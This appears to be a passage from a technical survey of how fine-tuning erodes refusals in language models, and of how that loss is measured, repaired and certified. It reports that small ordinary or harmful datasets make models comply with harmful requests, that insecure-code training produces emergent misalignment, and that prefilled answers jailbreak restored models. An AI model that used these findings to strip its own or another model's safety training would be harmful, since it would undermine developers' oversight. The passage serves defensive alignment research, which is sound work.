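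The table shows results for LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed in. Each cell gives the share of unsafe answers to new harmful requests, then accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Safe LoRA is an earlier method that projects a finished update onto directions derived from alignment.

| Setting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news topics, average for 0% to 20% harmful examples | 21.5% / 83.3% | 6.8% / 81.0% | 4.1% / 83.8% |
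| Four models, news topics, 10% harmful | 43.1% / 88.3% | 12.2% / 84.8% | 7.6% / 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, school maths, 10% harmful | 56.0% / 23.8% | 36.0% / 23.6% | 14.4% / 26.0% |

AsFT was the safest of the three methods in each setting and reduced accuracy little or not at all. Still, none of these averages meets a tolerance of 2%, and after training on school maths the model gave unsafe answers to one harmful request in seven.

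The explanation is less well supported than the results. Peng and colleagues found that models stay safe over a considerable distance along random directions, which are also almost perpendicular to d, so moving away from d is not generally dangerous. The table above compares d with one especially harmful direction out of billions.

The penalty may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.00063 between harmful updates and d, so less than a millionth of such an update's squared length lies along d. Penalising the rest of the update is then practically the same as penalising its full length. They also tried penalising only the part along d, and the unsafe rate stayed high, but this is a weak control because that penalty would restrain almost nothing. Penalising the full length or replacing d with a random direction would be a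 better control. Lisa, another method that limits how far the weights move, left 14.5% of answers unsafe in the setting shown in the table's first row, though it also differs from AsFT in other ways.

The formula also ignores the sign of a move along d. It doesn't penalize an update of −d, even though that update turns the aligned model back into the base model, which lacks safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning may never go that far.

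Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, also found evidence against a special safety direction. They took the strongest directions in the difference between aligned and base weights for five Llama and Qwen models. Keeping only the part of an update along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the update taught maths or harmful answers. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Harmful updates also overlapped more with useful updates than with the reversal of alignment.

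Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such directions control how much behaviour changes, but not whether the change is good or bad. Their experiments modified finished updates, whereas AsFT applies its penalty throughout training, when the model can still learn the task another way. Their results therefore cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' explanation but do not refute the measured improvement.

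### Rays from one model and lines between two

Most of these maps follow rays from one trained model, with no second trained model at the other end, so they don't establish linear mode connectivity. For example, a safe region could be shaped like a cross centred on the trained model. Safe lines would join the centre to the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its arms, but the midpoint between them, (0.5, 0.5), could be outside the region.

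Averaging two copies of a model, each with independent random noise of size σ added to its weights, gives the original model plus random noise of size σ/√2. If nearly all noise of that size is safe, the average is probably safe too. This argument does not cover the average of two fine-tuned models, because their differences from the original are not random.

Peng and colleagues also measured safety along lines between trained models. The unsafe rate fell along the line from the base version of LLaMA2 to the chat version, then levelled off near the chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples and projected each epoch's weights onto the line from the original model to the final one. Each epoch moved the model further from its starting point, until it left the safety basin. A copy trained on the same examples plus 100 safe ones stayed inside the basin.

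The fine-tuning maps in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* follow the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one but extend far beyond it. The researchers rescaled each update to the length of the random noise. In their published table of random noise, the first step is 0.0005, which corresponds to a total length of about 42. If the fine-tuning maps used the same steps, their first tested point is well past the Alpaca model, which is only 3.14 from the original. Such a map would show the effect of enlarging the update more than tenfold, which would not help in choosing an α between 0 and 1.

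## Why fine-tuning can leave the safe region, and how it is corrected

Fine-tuning can make a chat model comply with harmful requests even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse more reliably, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither copy then gave an unsafe answer to any request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, the first copy gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests and the second to 59.6%.

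Most of the experiments below measured refusal, but those on early stopping measured emergent misalignment.

### Why a random update would do little harm

Suppose refusals depend on d sensitive directions in a weight space with n dimensions. A random update has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 100 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and points out that real fine-tuning does far more damage than the result predicts.

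Fine-tuning updates are not random, and some training examples might push directly against refusals. Guo and colleagues tested whether removing such examples solves the problem by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The unsafe rates were 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples, so choosing data by its initial gradient helps, but most of the damage remains. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for how training can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still end up moving along them.

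### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix, F, describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the probabilities of a model's answers. For a given prompt and answer, let s be the gradient of the answer's log probability with respect to the weights. F is the average of ssᵀ over prompts and answers sampled from the model. For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is the average squared slope of the log probability along v. The sensitive directions are those in which this value is largest.

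For example, suppose a single weight equals the log-odds of refusing a request, and the model refuses with probability 0.9. With respect to that weight, the log probability of refusing has a slope of 0.1, and the log probability of complying has a slope of −0.9. F is therefore 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Springer and colleagues measure lost behaviour by how far the average log probability of the desired answers falls. For a small update u, they show that

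lost behaviour ≈ ½uᵀFu.

In the example, changing the weight by 0.2 increases the lost behaviour by about ½ × 0.09 × 0.2² = 0.0018. The formula assumes that the original model gives every answer with exactly the desired probability. Under this assumption, no small change can improve the model, so the lost behaviour has zero slope and curvature F at the original weights. The error in the approximation is at most proportional to the cube of the update's length.

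### How curvature can bend training towards sensitive directions

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H its Hessian, and let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
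2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the bending of the training path has a component in those directions, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After training for a short time t, the displacement is

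θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term causes almost no movement in the sensitive directions, because the gradient is initially perpendicular to them. The second term can cause movement in those directions, so the displacement there grows as t². The amount of lost behaviour depends on the square of this displacement, so it is at least about ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. (The published result also multiplies this by λ, although γ already includes the curvature of F.) Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the displacement by 4 and the amount of lost behaviour by 16. If the gradient had initially pointed in a sensitive direction, the displacement would grow as t and the amount of lost behaviour as t².

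For example, suppose two weights, x and y, start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy, and refusals depend only on y, with a Fisher value of 80. The first step changes only x, but the loss's slope in y equals x, so as x grows, training pushes y down. After time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, so the harm is about 10t⁴, which is 0.001 at t = 0.1 and 0.016 at t = 0.2.

### The overlap-score experiments

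Springer and colleagues tested the static part of this theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each weight matrix, they estimated F from the gradients on 100 safe answers, after randomly compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the method itself produces some of this concentration.

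Their overlap score is uᵀFu, where u is the compressed update, and it equals twice the predicted harm. It can be computed once the update is finished, without testing the fine-tuned model's answers. They compared the scores for seven datasets with the harmfulness of the resulting models. To measure harmfulness, a second language model rated each model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

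| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
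| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the summaries, maths problems and random Alpaca examples scored much lower. Another set of Alpaca examples, which other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, made both models much more harmful, but its overlap scores did not clearly differ from those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of topics in Alpaca may explain this.

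With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. One suggested explanation is that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which would make an F computed before fine-tuning less relevant.

The score also grows with the squared length of the update, and the comparison does not control for length. A dataset that changes the weights more would therefore tend to score higher. The experiments did not track harm during training, so they do not test the quartic law.

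### Whether the loss of safety is inevitable

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their three conditions. They did not measure γ, which would take too much computation, so it is unknown whether the third condition holds in these models. Two of their results also count against a more general claim, because LoRA fine-tuning on either summaries or maths left Llama with a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below the original 1.11.

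The proof has a gap early in training. Its lower bound on the harm is a term in t⁴ minus an error term in t³. At t = 0.01, t³ is 100 times as large as t⁴, so the bound can be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any harm. At large t, the approximations behind both terms become inaccurate. The two-weight example avoids the problem only because its harm is exactly quadratic. The quartic law may still hold for some intermediate values of t, but the proof does not establish this.

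The assumption that the starting model is optimal also matters. In the one-weight example, a model that refuses with probability 0.9 is optimal only if 0.9 is the target. If the model should always refuse, lowering the weight by 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.02 from the slope alone, more than ten times the 0.0018 from the curvature. Harm can then begin immediately, without curvature coupling. A weaker assumption in the appendix still implies that no small change to the weights could improve the behaviour, but Peng and colleagues found slightly perturbed copies of LLaMA2 that resisted some jailbreaks better than the original.

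Springer and colleagues also argue that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. But their theorem is about ordinary gradient descent and doesn't cover methods that project every step. In the two-weight example, deleting the y component of each gradient keeps y at zero throughout training. Projecting every step can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training.

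Guo and colleagues report that refusal training lowered the largest eigenvalue of F about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, while the equivalent figure for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that the model can still recognise harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into refusals.

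The rise in F may be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues computed F only from the slope for the refusal answer. In the one-weight example, this slope is 0.01 when the model refuses with probability 0.99 and 0.5 when it refuses half the time, so the squared slope is 2,500 times as large in the second case. But weaker refusals would not explain why the sharpening appeared only in the last layers while the middle layers became flatter.

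They also copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. But the model computes its next-token scores almost directly from this output, so copying it would restore most of the gap wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

Even if a few directions are sensitive, they may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing such directions reduced usefulness and harmfulness together, and when they repeated the analysis for individual layers, no layer separated the two. Harmful requests and maths problems also produced overlapping patterns of activations (the values inside the network), and the activations for two sets of harmful requests were not consistently more alike than those for a harmful set and a maths set. Blocking the sensitive directions would therefore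 also hinder useful learning.

Separation may be easier in activations than in weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. This kept broad misalignment at 0.0%, compared with 27.5% for an equal number of random directions. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient changed nothing.

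### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

A little further training on safety examples can repair much of the damage. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the unsafe rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair left general abilities mostly intact, though one model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

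*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a more targeted repair. It raises the loss on harmful answers while trying to keep the loss on ordinary examples from rising by more than 0.1. The basic step is

u = H⁻¹g,

where H is now the Hessian of the loss on ordinary examples and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. If g is (1, 1) and H has curvatures of 100 and 1 in the two directions, the step is (0.01, 1). The repair therefore makes most of its changes where ordinary performance is least sensitive. To keep the calculation manageable, the method changes only the LoRA weights and approximates H⁻¹ from a series of gradients.

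The table shows results for models fine-tuned on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The unsafe rates are for 382 harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe answers: original / fine-tuned / restored | School maths: original / fine-tuned / restored | Loss on new task: fine-tuned / restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% / 25.5% / 3.0% | 75.2% / 72.4% / 76.5% | 1.2 / 1.3 |
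| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% / 24.7% / 1.5% | 76.4% / 60.2% / 75.1% | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 21.4% / 0.0% | 20.1% / 19.6% / 22.1% | 1.1 / 1.3 |

Two of the three restored models meet a tolerance of 2%. Restoration slightly raises the loss on the new task, by about 0.2 on test examples for two models. The method controls the size of its steps but does not strictly enforce the limit of 0.1.

Restored refusals can still be fragile. When attackers supplied the first few words of the answer, the restored Llama-3.1 gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

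The paper's argument that fine-tuning leaves safety intact is weaker than its results. In four of six models, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.99. But the correlation would be exactly 1 if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, which would make all of them more likely.

The repair also more than doubled Qwen's VISAGE score, but that score is measured along random directions, so it does not test the line from the fine-tuned model to the restored one. The experiments leave out interpolation towards the original model, which is a simple alternative to the repair.

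### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The Fisher matrix can also guide fine-tuning itself. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty proportional to ½uᵀFu to the new task's loss, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts it to preserve refusals. F has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a language model. As *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, a common approximation keeps only the diagonal, with one entry per weight.

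The diagonal of F can be misleading when behaviour depends on combinations of weights. Suppose refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, and all four entries of F equal 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does no harm, while raising both by 1 does 2 units of harm. The diagonal alone predicts 1 unit of harm in both cases.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tackle this problem by changing the coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, works as follows:

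1. Run harmful requests with refusals through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix W.
2. Find a rotation U that lines up the coordinate axes with the strongest directions in those inputs.
3. Rewrite W as W̃ = WU. Since W = W̃Uᵀ, the network still computes the same function.
4. Freeze the entries of W̃ that have the largest gradients on the safety examples, usually 10% of them, and train the rest.

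For example, if every recorded input is a multiple of (1, 1), both columns of W affect refusals. After the rotation, only the first column of W̃ does. Freezing that column preserves the layer's output for those inputs, and fine-tuning can still change the second column.

The table compares WSR-Tune with ordinary full fine-tuning on maths. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that do not begin with a standard refusal phrase, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The maths test was harder for Llama-3.1 than for the other models.

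| Model | Unsafe answers: ordinary / WSR-Tune | Maths accuracy: ordinary / WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% / 6.9% | 41.2% / 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% / 1.4% | 45.9% / 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% / 5.6% | 12.1% / 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% / 2.7% | 67.3% / 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% / 5.0% | 69.8% / 70.8% |

WSR-Tune lowered the unsafe rate in every model, though only slightly in Gemma, and usually improved maths accuracy. AsFT, which penalises changes away from the alignment direction, had a slightly lower unsafe rate on Llama-2-7B (5.3%) but scored only 19.7% on maths.

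Much of the benefit may come from freezing weights rather than from the rotation. On Llama-2-7B, freezing important weights in their original coordinates cut the unsafe rate from 20.8% to 9.2% and kept maths accuracy at 40.4%. Adding the rotation cut the unsafe rate by only another 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rotation mattered much more in a separate experiment with a safety-tuned version of the same model. There, the unsafe rate was 53.8% with no freezing, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune. The main experiments tested only the finished models, not points along a path.

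More general restrictions also help, but less so over longer training. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples without extra refusal training, the unsafe rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% with full fine-tuning but fell to 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the unsafe rate with LoRA reached 44.8%. A training method that favours flat regions of the loss protected less well than LoRA, with an unsafe rate of 63.3% after 100 examples.

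Full fine-tuning in these experiments was also unusually destructive. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The loss of refusals was therefore part of broader damage, and gentler training settings might have reduced both.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

If a model learns its new task before harmful side effects appear, the simplest correction is to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with LoRA on insecure code and trained a control copy of each on secure code. They compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings on topics such as harm, deception and power. Another language model scored each completion for alignment.

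Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were more misaligned than their controls in both training runs. Three others were more misaligned in one run. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference from the control.

| Model and run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
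| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. But finding no significant difference does not prove that a model meets a tolerance, since the test could miss a small difference. The late onset of misalignment is also consistent with the quartic law, which predicts only 0.16% of the final harm at step 8 of 40, but a threshold in behaviour could produce the same pattern.

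Early stopping fails when the new task is too closely tied to the harm. During fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence completions, on average 39% of the way through. No model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Truthfulness was easier to protect. The researchers looked for a checkpoint that was safe on a separate truthfulness test in six medical cases, and in four of them they found one that kept at least 90% of the task.

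Some commercial fine-tuning services do not give customers access to checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Longer training can also undo other protections. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraints on a model's internal features worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

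Of these corrections, early stopping comes closest to having been tested along a path, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured alignment at about eight checkpoints in each run. These checkpoints lie on the training path, so the results do not show whether models on the straight line between the original model and a safe checkpoint are also aligned.

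## Regions of weights with a guarantee

Testing a few checkpoints, or a few points on a line, leaves every model in between untested. A certificate is a proof that all models in some region of weight space meet a stated requirement, so an update that stays in the region needs no new test of that requirement. Researchers have obtained certificates either by averaging over random noise or by limiting each weight. A worked example applies the noise method to refusal of harmful requests. In tests, weight limits preserved accuracy on an old task or, in game-playing agents, the avoidance of dangerous moves.

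### Averaging over random noise

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for protecting classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Let S be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Add random noise of size σ to every weight, and let p(θ) be the average score of the noisy copies of θ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, from θ₀ to θ₁, then

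p(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the model. A short move shifts the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and their average scores must be similar, even if scores vary sharply between individual models. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates models that score 1 from models that score 0, and fine-tuning moves the model straight toward it. If 90% of the cloud scores 1, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. After a move of length σ, the boundary is 0.28σ away and about 61% of the cloud still scores 1.

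For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper puts the average refusal score at 0.9 or more with noise of 0.003, based on random samples and 99% confidence. After an update of length 0.001, the guaranteed average is 0.83. At 0.003 it is 0.61, and at about 0.0038 it reaches 0.5. (A simpler version of the theorem, in which the average falls by at most D/(σ√(2π)), gives 0.50 at a length of 0.003.)

These updates are tiny. Changing each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 gives an update of length 0.84. The bound is practically zero for both the AdvBench update (length 0.071) and the Alpaca update (length 3.14). Interpolation could shrink the Alpaca update until the bound is 0.5, but only with an α of about 0.0012, which would remove nearly everything the model had learned during fine-tuning.

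The paper acknowledges that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. It gives the region a radius of 0.01, but at that distance a model with a starting score of 0.9 is guaranteed a score of only 0.02. The radius grows in proportion to the noise a model can tolerate, and according to the paper, larger models should have a larger region. But for the region to cover the Alpaca update, Qwen2.5-7B would have to tolerate about 800 times as much noise.

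The theorem also covers the average of the noisy models, not the fine-tuned model. To get that average, a developer would have to draw fresh noise for each request. The paper suggests that a single draw is enough and supports this with a bound that depends on how fast the score can change with the weights. But if answers are deterministic and scored as right or wrong, the score jumps whenever an answer flips, so that rate has no finite limit.

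*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used smoothing over weights for a narrower purpose, to protect a watermark that lets a model's owner recognise a copy. Removing the watermark requires moving the weights by more than a certain distance.

### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from a requirement on the model's behaviour and look for a region of weights that meets it. They score behaviour with φ, where lower is better, and δ is the highest average score they allow. A locally invariant domain is a connected region that contains the current model and in which every model has an average score of at most δ. The current model alone qualifies if it meets this tolerance, but a single point leaves no room for updates. They therefore define a maximal domain as the largest locally invariant domain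 under a chosen measure of size, such as volume. If one region contains another, the best model in the larger region for a new task is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

Methods for finding guaranteed regions mostly use boxes, because searching through regions of every possible shape is impractical. A box gives each weight an interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and contains every network whose weights all lie within their intervals. Storing a box takes only two numbers per weight.

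### Bounding every network in the box

A box contains infinitely many networks, so testing them one by one is impossible. Interval bound propagation computes the range of values each neuron could take. Suppose the input is 2 and is multiplied by two weights in turn, each between 0.9 and 1.1. After the first multiplication, the value is between 1.8 and 2.2. After the second, it is between 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42.

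When a neuron adds several inputs, the method adds the lower ends of their ranges and the upper ends separately. To multiply two ranges that include negative numbers, it multiplies every combination of their ends and keeps the smallest and largest products. It applies an increasing function such as ReLU directly to each end. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

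For a classifier, the last step compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for each other class. If the right class's score is still higher, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. For instance, a right class scoring between 2.0 and 3.0 is certain to score higher than a wrong class between 0.5 and 1.8, but not one between 0.5 and 2.1. The share of examples that pass this test is the certified accuracy, and every network in the box has at least that accuracy on the full set of examples tested.

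The true minimum may be much higher, because interval arithmetic does not account for values that rise and fall together. Suppose two neurons copy the same value, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. The method also considers the worst network separately for each example, although a single network may not be the worst on all of them. Both errors can only lower the computed minimum, so the method may reject a good box but will not certify a bad one.

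Real variation grows with depth too. An input of 2 multiplied by ten successive weights, each between 0.9 and 1.1, could become anything from 0.70 to 5.19. A useful certificate for a deep network may therefore require very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this to affect the early layers most, since their ranges pass through all the later ones. The early layers may end up almost frozen, leaving most of the room for change in the last few.

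### Searching for a useful box

The search uses a primal-dual method, which adjusts the box and a penalty in turn. Let U be the upper bound on the average score in the box. The method works with

L = size of the box + λ(δ − U),

where λ is the penalty for exceeding the tolerance. One step changes the intervals to increase L. The next raises λ if U is above δ and lowers it, though never below zero, if U is under δ. (The update formulas printed in the paper have both signs reversed.) Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful slope, which is why the search uses the probability of the right answer instead. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

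A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the search kept widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed nearly fixed. The boxes that left the most room for learning appeared early in the search, so the method saves several boxes along the way and certifies each one. Training can then use whichever box suits the new task best.

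Freezing some weights before the search also helped. In one test, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to tell all the digits apart. With an ordinary box, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. Freezing 5% of the weights, chosen for their importance to the first pair, raised this to 39%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. A poor sample would make the box less useful but would not invalidate the certificate.

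### Keeping an update in the box

The box works with any training method. After each step, the developer resets any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. For example, if a weight's interval is 0.9 to 1.1 and training sets the weight to 1.25, the developer resets it to 1.1.

Clipping each weight separately usually preserves more of an update than interpolation does. Suppose two weights may each change by up to 0.1, and fine-tuning changes them by 0.05 and 0.5. Interpolation has to shrink the whole update to a fifth, which leaves changes of 0.01 and 0.1. Clipping leaves 0.05 and 0.1. Both results are in the box and so meet the requirement, but neither is certain to perform well on the new task.

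A box is convex, so the straight line between any two networks in a certified box stays in the box, and every network on that line meets the requirement. For example, if a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 in both networks, it is also between 0.9 and 1.1 in any weighted average of them. There is no need to sample the lines. The guarantee does not rule out a barrier, because performance may still dip in the middle of a line as long as it stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% error, two networks could each have an error of 2% and their average an error of 9%.

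The boxes saved during one search all contain the original model, so together they form a connected region, but it need not be convex. A line from the original to a model in any of the boxes is safe, while a line between models in two different boxes may leave both.

To protect several tasks, the method finds a box for each and keeps only the part they share. If a weight can be between 0.9 and 1.1 for one task and between 1.0 and 1.3 for another, the shared range is 1.0 to 1.1. Any network in the intersection meets every task's requirement, and the intersection is itself a box, so it is convex. Each new task can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, so the network may eventually have almost no room to learn.

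### InterContiNet

Weight intervals for this purpose go back to InterContiNet, a method for learning one task after another without stored data. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. For each task, InterContiNet first trains the centre of the box formed by the intervals. It then sets the intervals as wide as the previous task's box allows and narrows them until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy. The next task's box must lie inside this one.

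In a test on clothing images, the network scored 95.3% on the first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task's training examples is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With the fraction set at 5%, the guarantee drops to about 4.8%, but accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90% throughout, so a weak guarantee does not mean that a model will forget much.

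The table shows average accuracy after five tasks, each with two classes. In the "task known" setting, the network is given the pair of classes to choose between. In the "two answers" setting, it gives one of the same two answers, such as odd or even, for every task. In the "all classes" setting, it chooses among all ten classes. The LwF method trains the network to keep its earlier outputs.

| Data and setting | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Joint training |
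|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits, two answers | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, all classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two answers | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

In every setting, InterContiNet was about as accurate as EWC, which offers no guarantee, or more accurate. InterContiNet was usually less accurate than LwF, and it can't use batch normalisation, because that relies on running averages that later training would change unpredictably.

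### Tests of the larger boxes

InterContiNet stops at a box that meets its accuracy target, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. They compared the two methods on the same kinds of task. On the digits, their method was competitive with EWC and LwF and also gave a guarantee, while InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving little room for new tasks. In the two-answer setting, their method kept more accuracy on the first pair than the methods they compared it with. Storing old examples and using them to recompute the box improved the results in the two harder settings.

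On CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet-18 on the first task but certified and updated only the final classifier. Their results were again competitive, while InterContiNet adapted poorly to the different settings. In the two-answer setting, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the uncertified methods' measured accuracy. Worst-case figures are usually lower than measured ones, but a guarantee of 70% accuracy is not enough for a developer who needs 90%.

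The new method was also faster than InterContiNet. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, while InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of their method's extra time to finding the box, but that step took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, slightly less than half.

The researchers then froze five language embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained a single linear layer on their output to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments. They certified a box of weights for that layer and trained it within the box on five other collections. This constraint sometimes reduced accuracy on the new data slightly, but in other cases accuracy matched or beat the uncertified baseline. The certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would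 keep a substantial part of its original accuracy.

A similar test started with a sentiment classifier for English text and updated it for other languages. The guarantees were again useful, and with several embedding models, accuracy on the new languages was close to that of an EWC baseline. In each test, however, the baseline used only one embedding model. Where certified training with a different embedding model beat the baseline, the gain may have come from better embeddings rather than from the training.

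A single linear layer is also the easiest case for this method. Each output depends on its own weights, so the interval bounds for an example are exact, without the looseness that builds up in deep networks. Straight lines between two settings of the layer's weights already have no loss barrier, as with edits to a network's last layer. These experiments show that certificates can be useful for a classifier on top of a language model, but not that intervals could certify a whole language model. They also didn't test refusal, since the task was to recognise hate speech.

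### How many examples a certificate needs

Interval bounds cover every network in the box, but only on the examples tested. To extend the guarantee to new examples from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a probability β of a false certificate, the bound on the sample must satisfy

U ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

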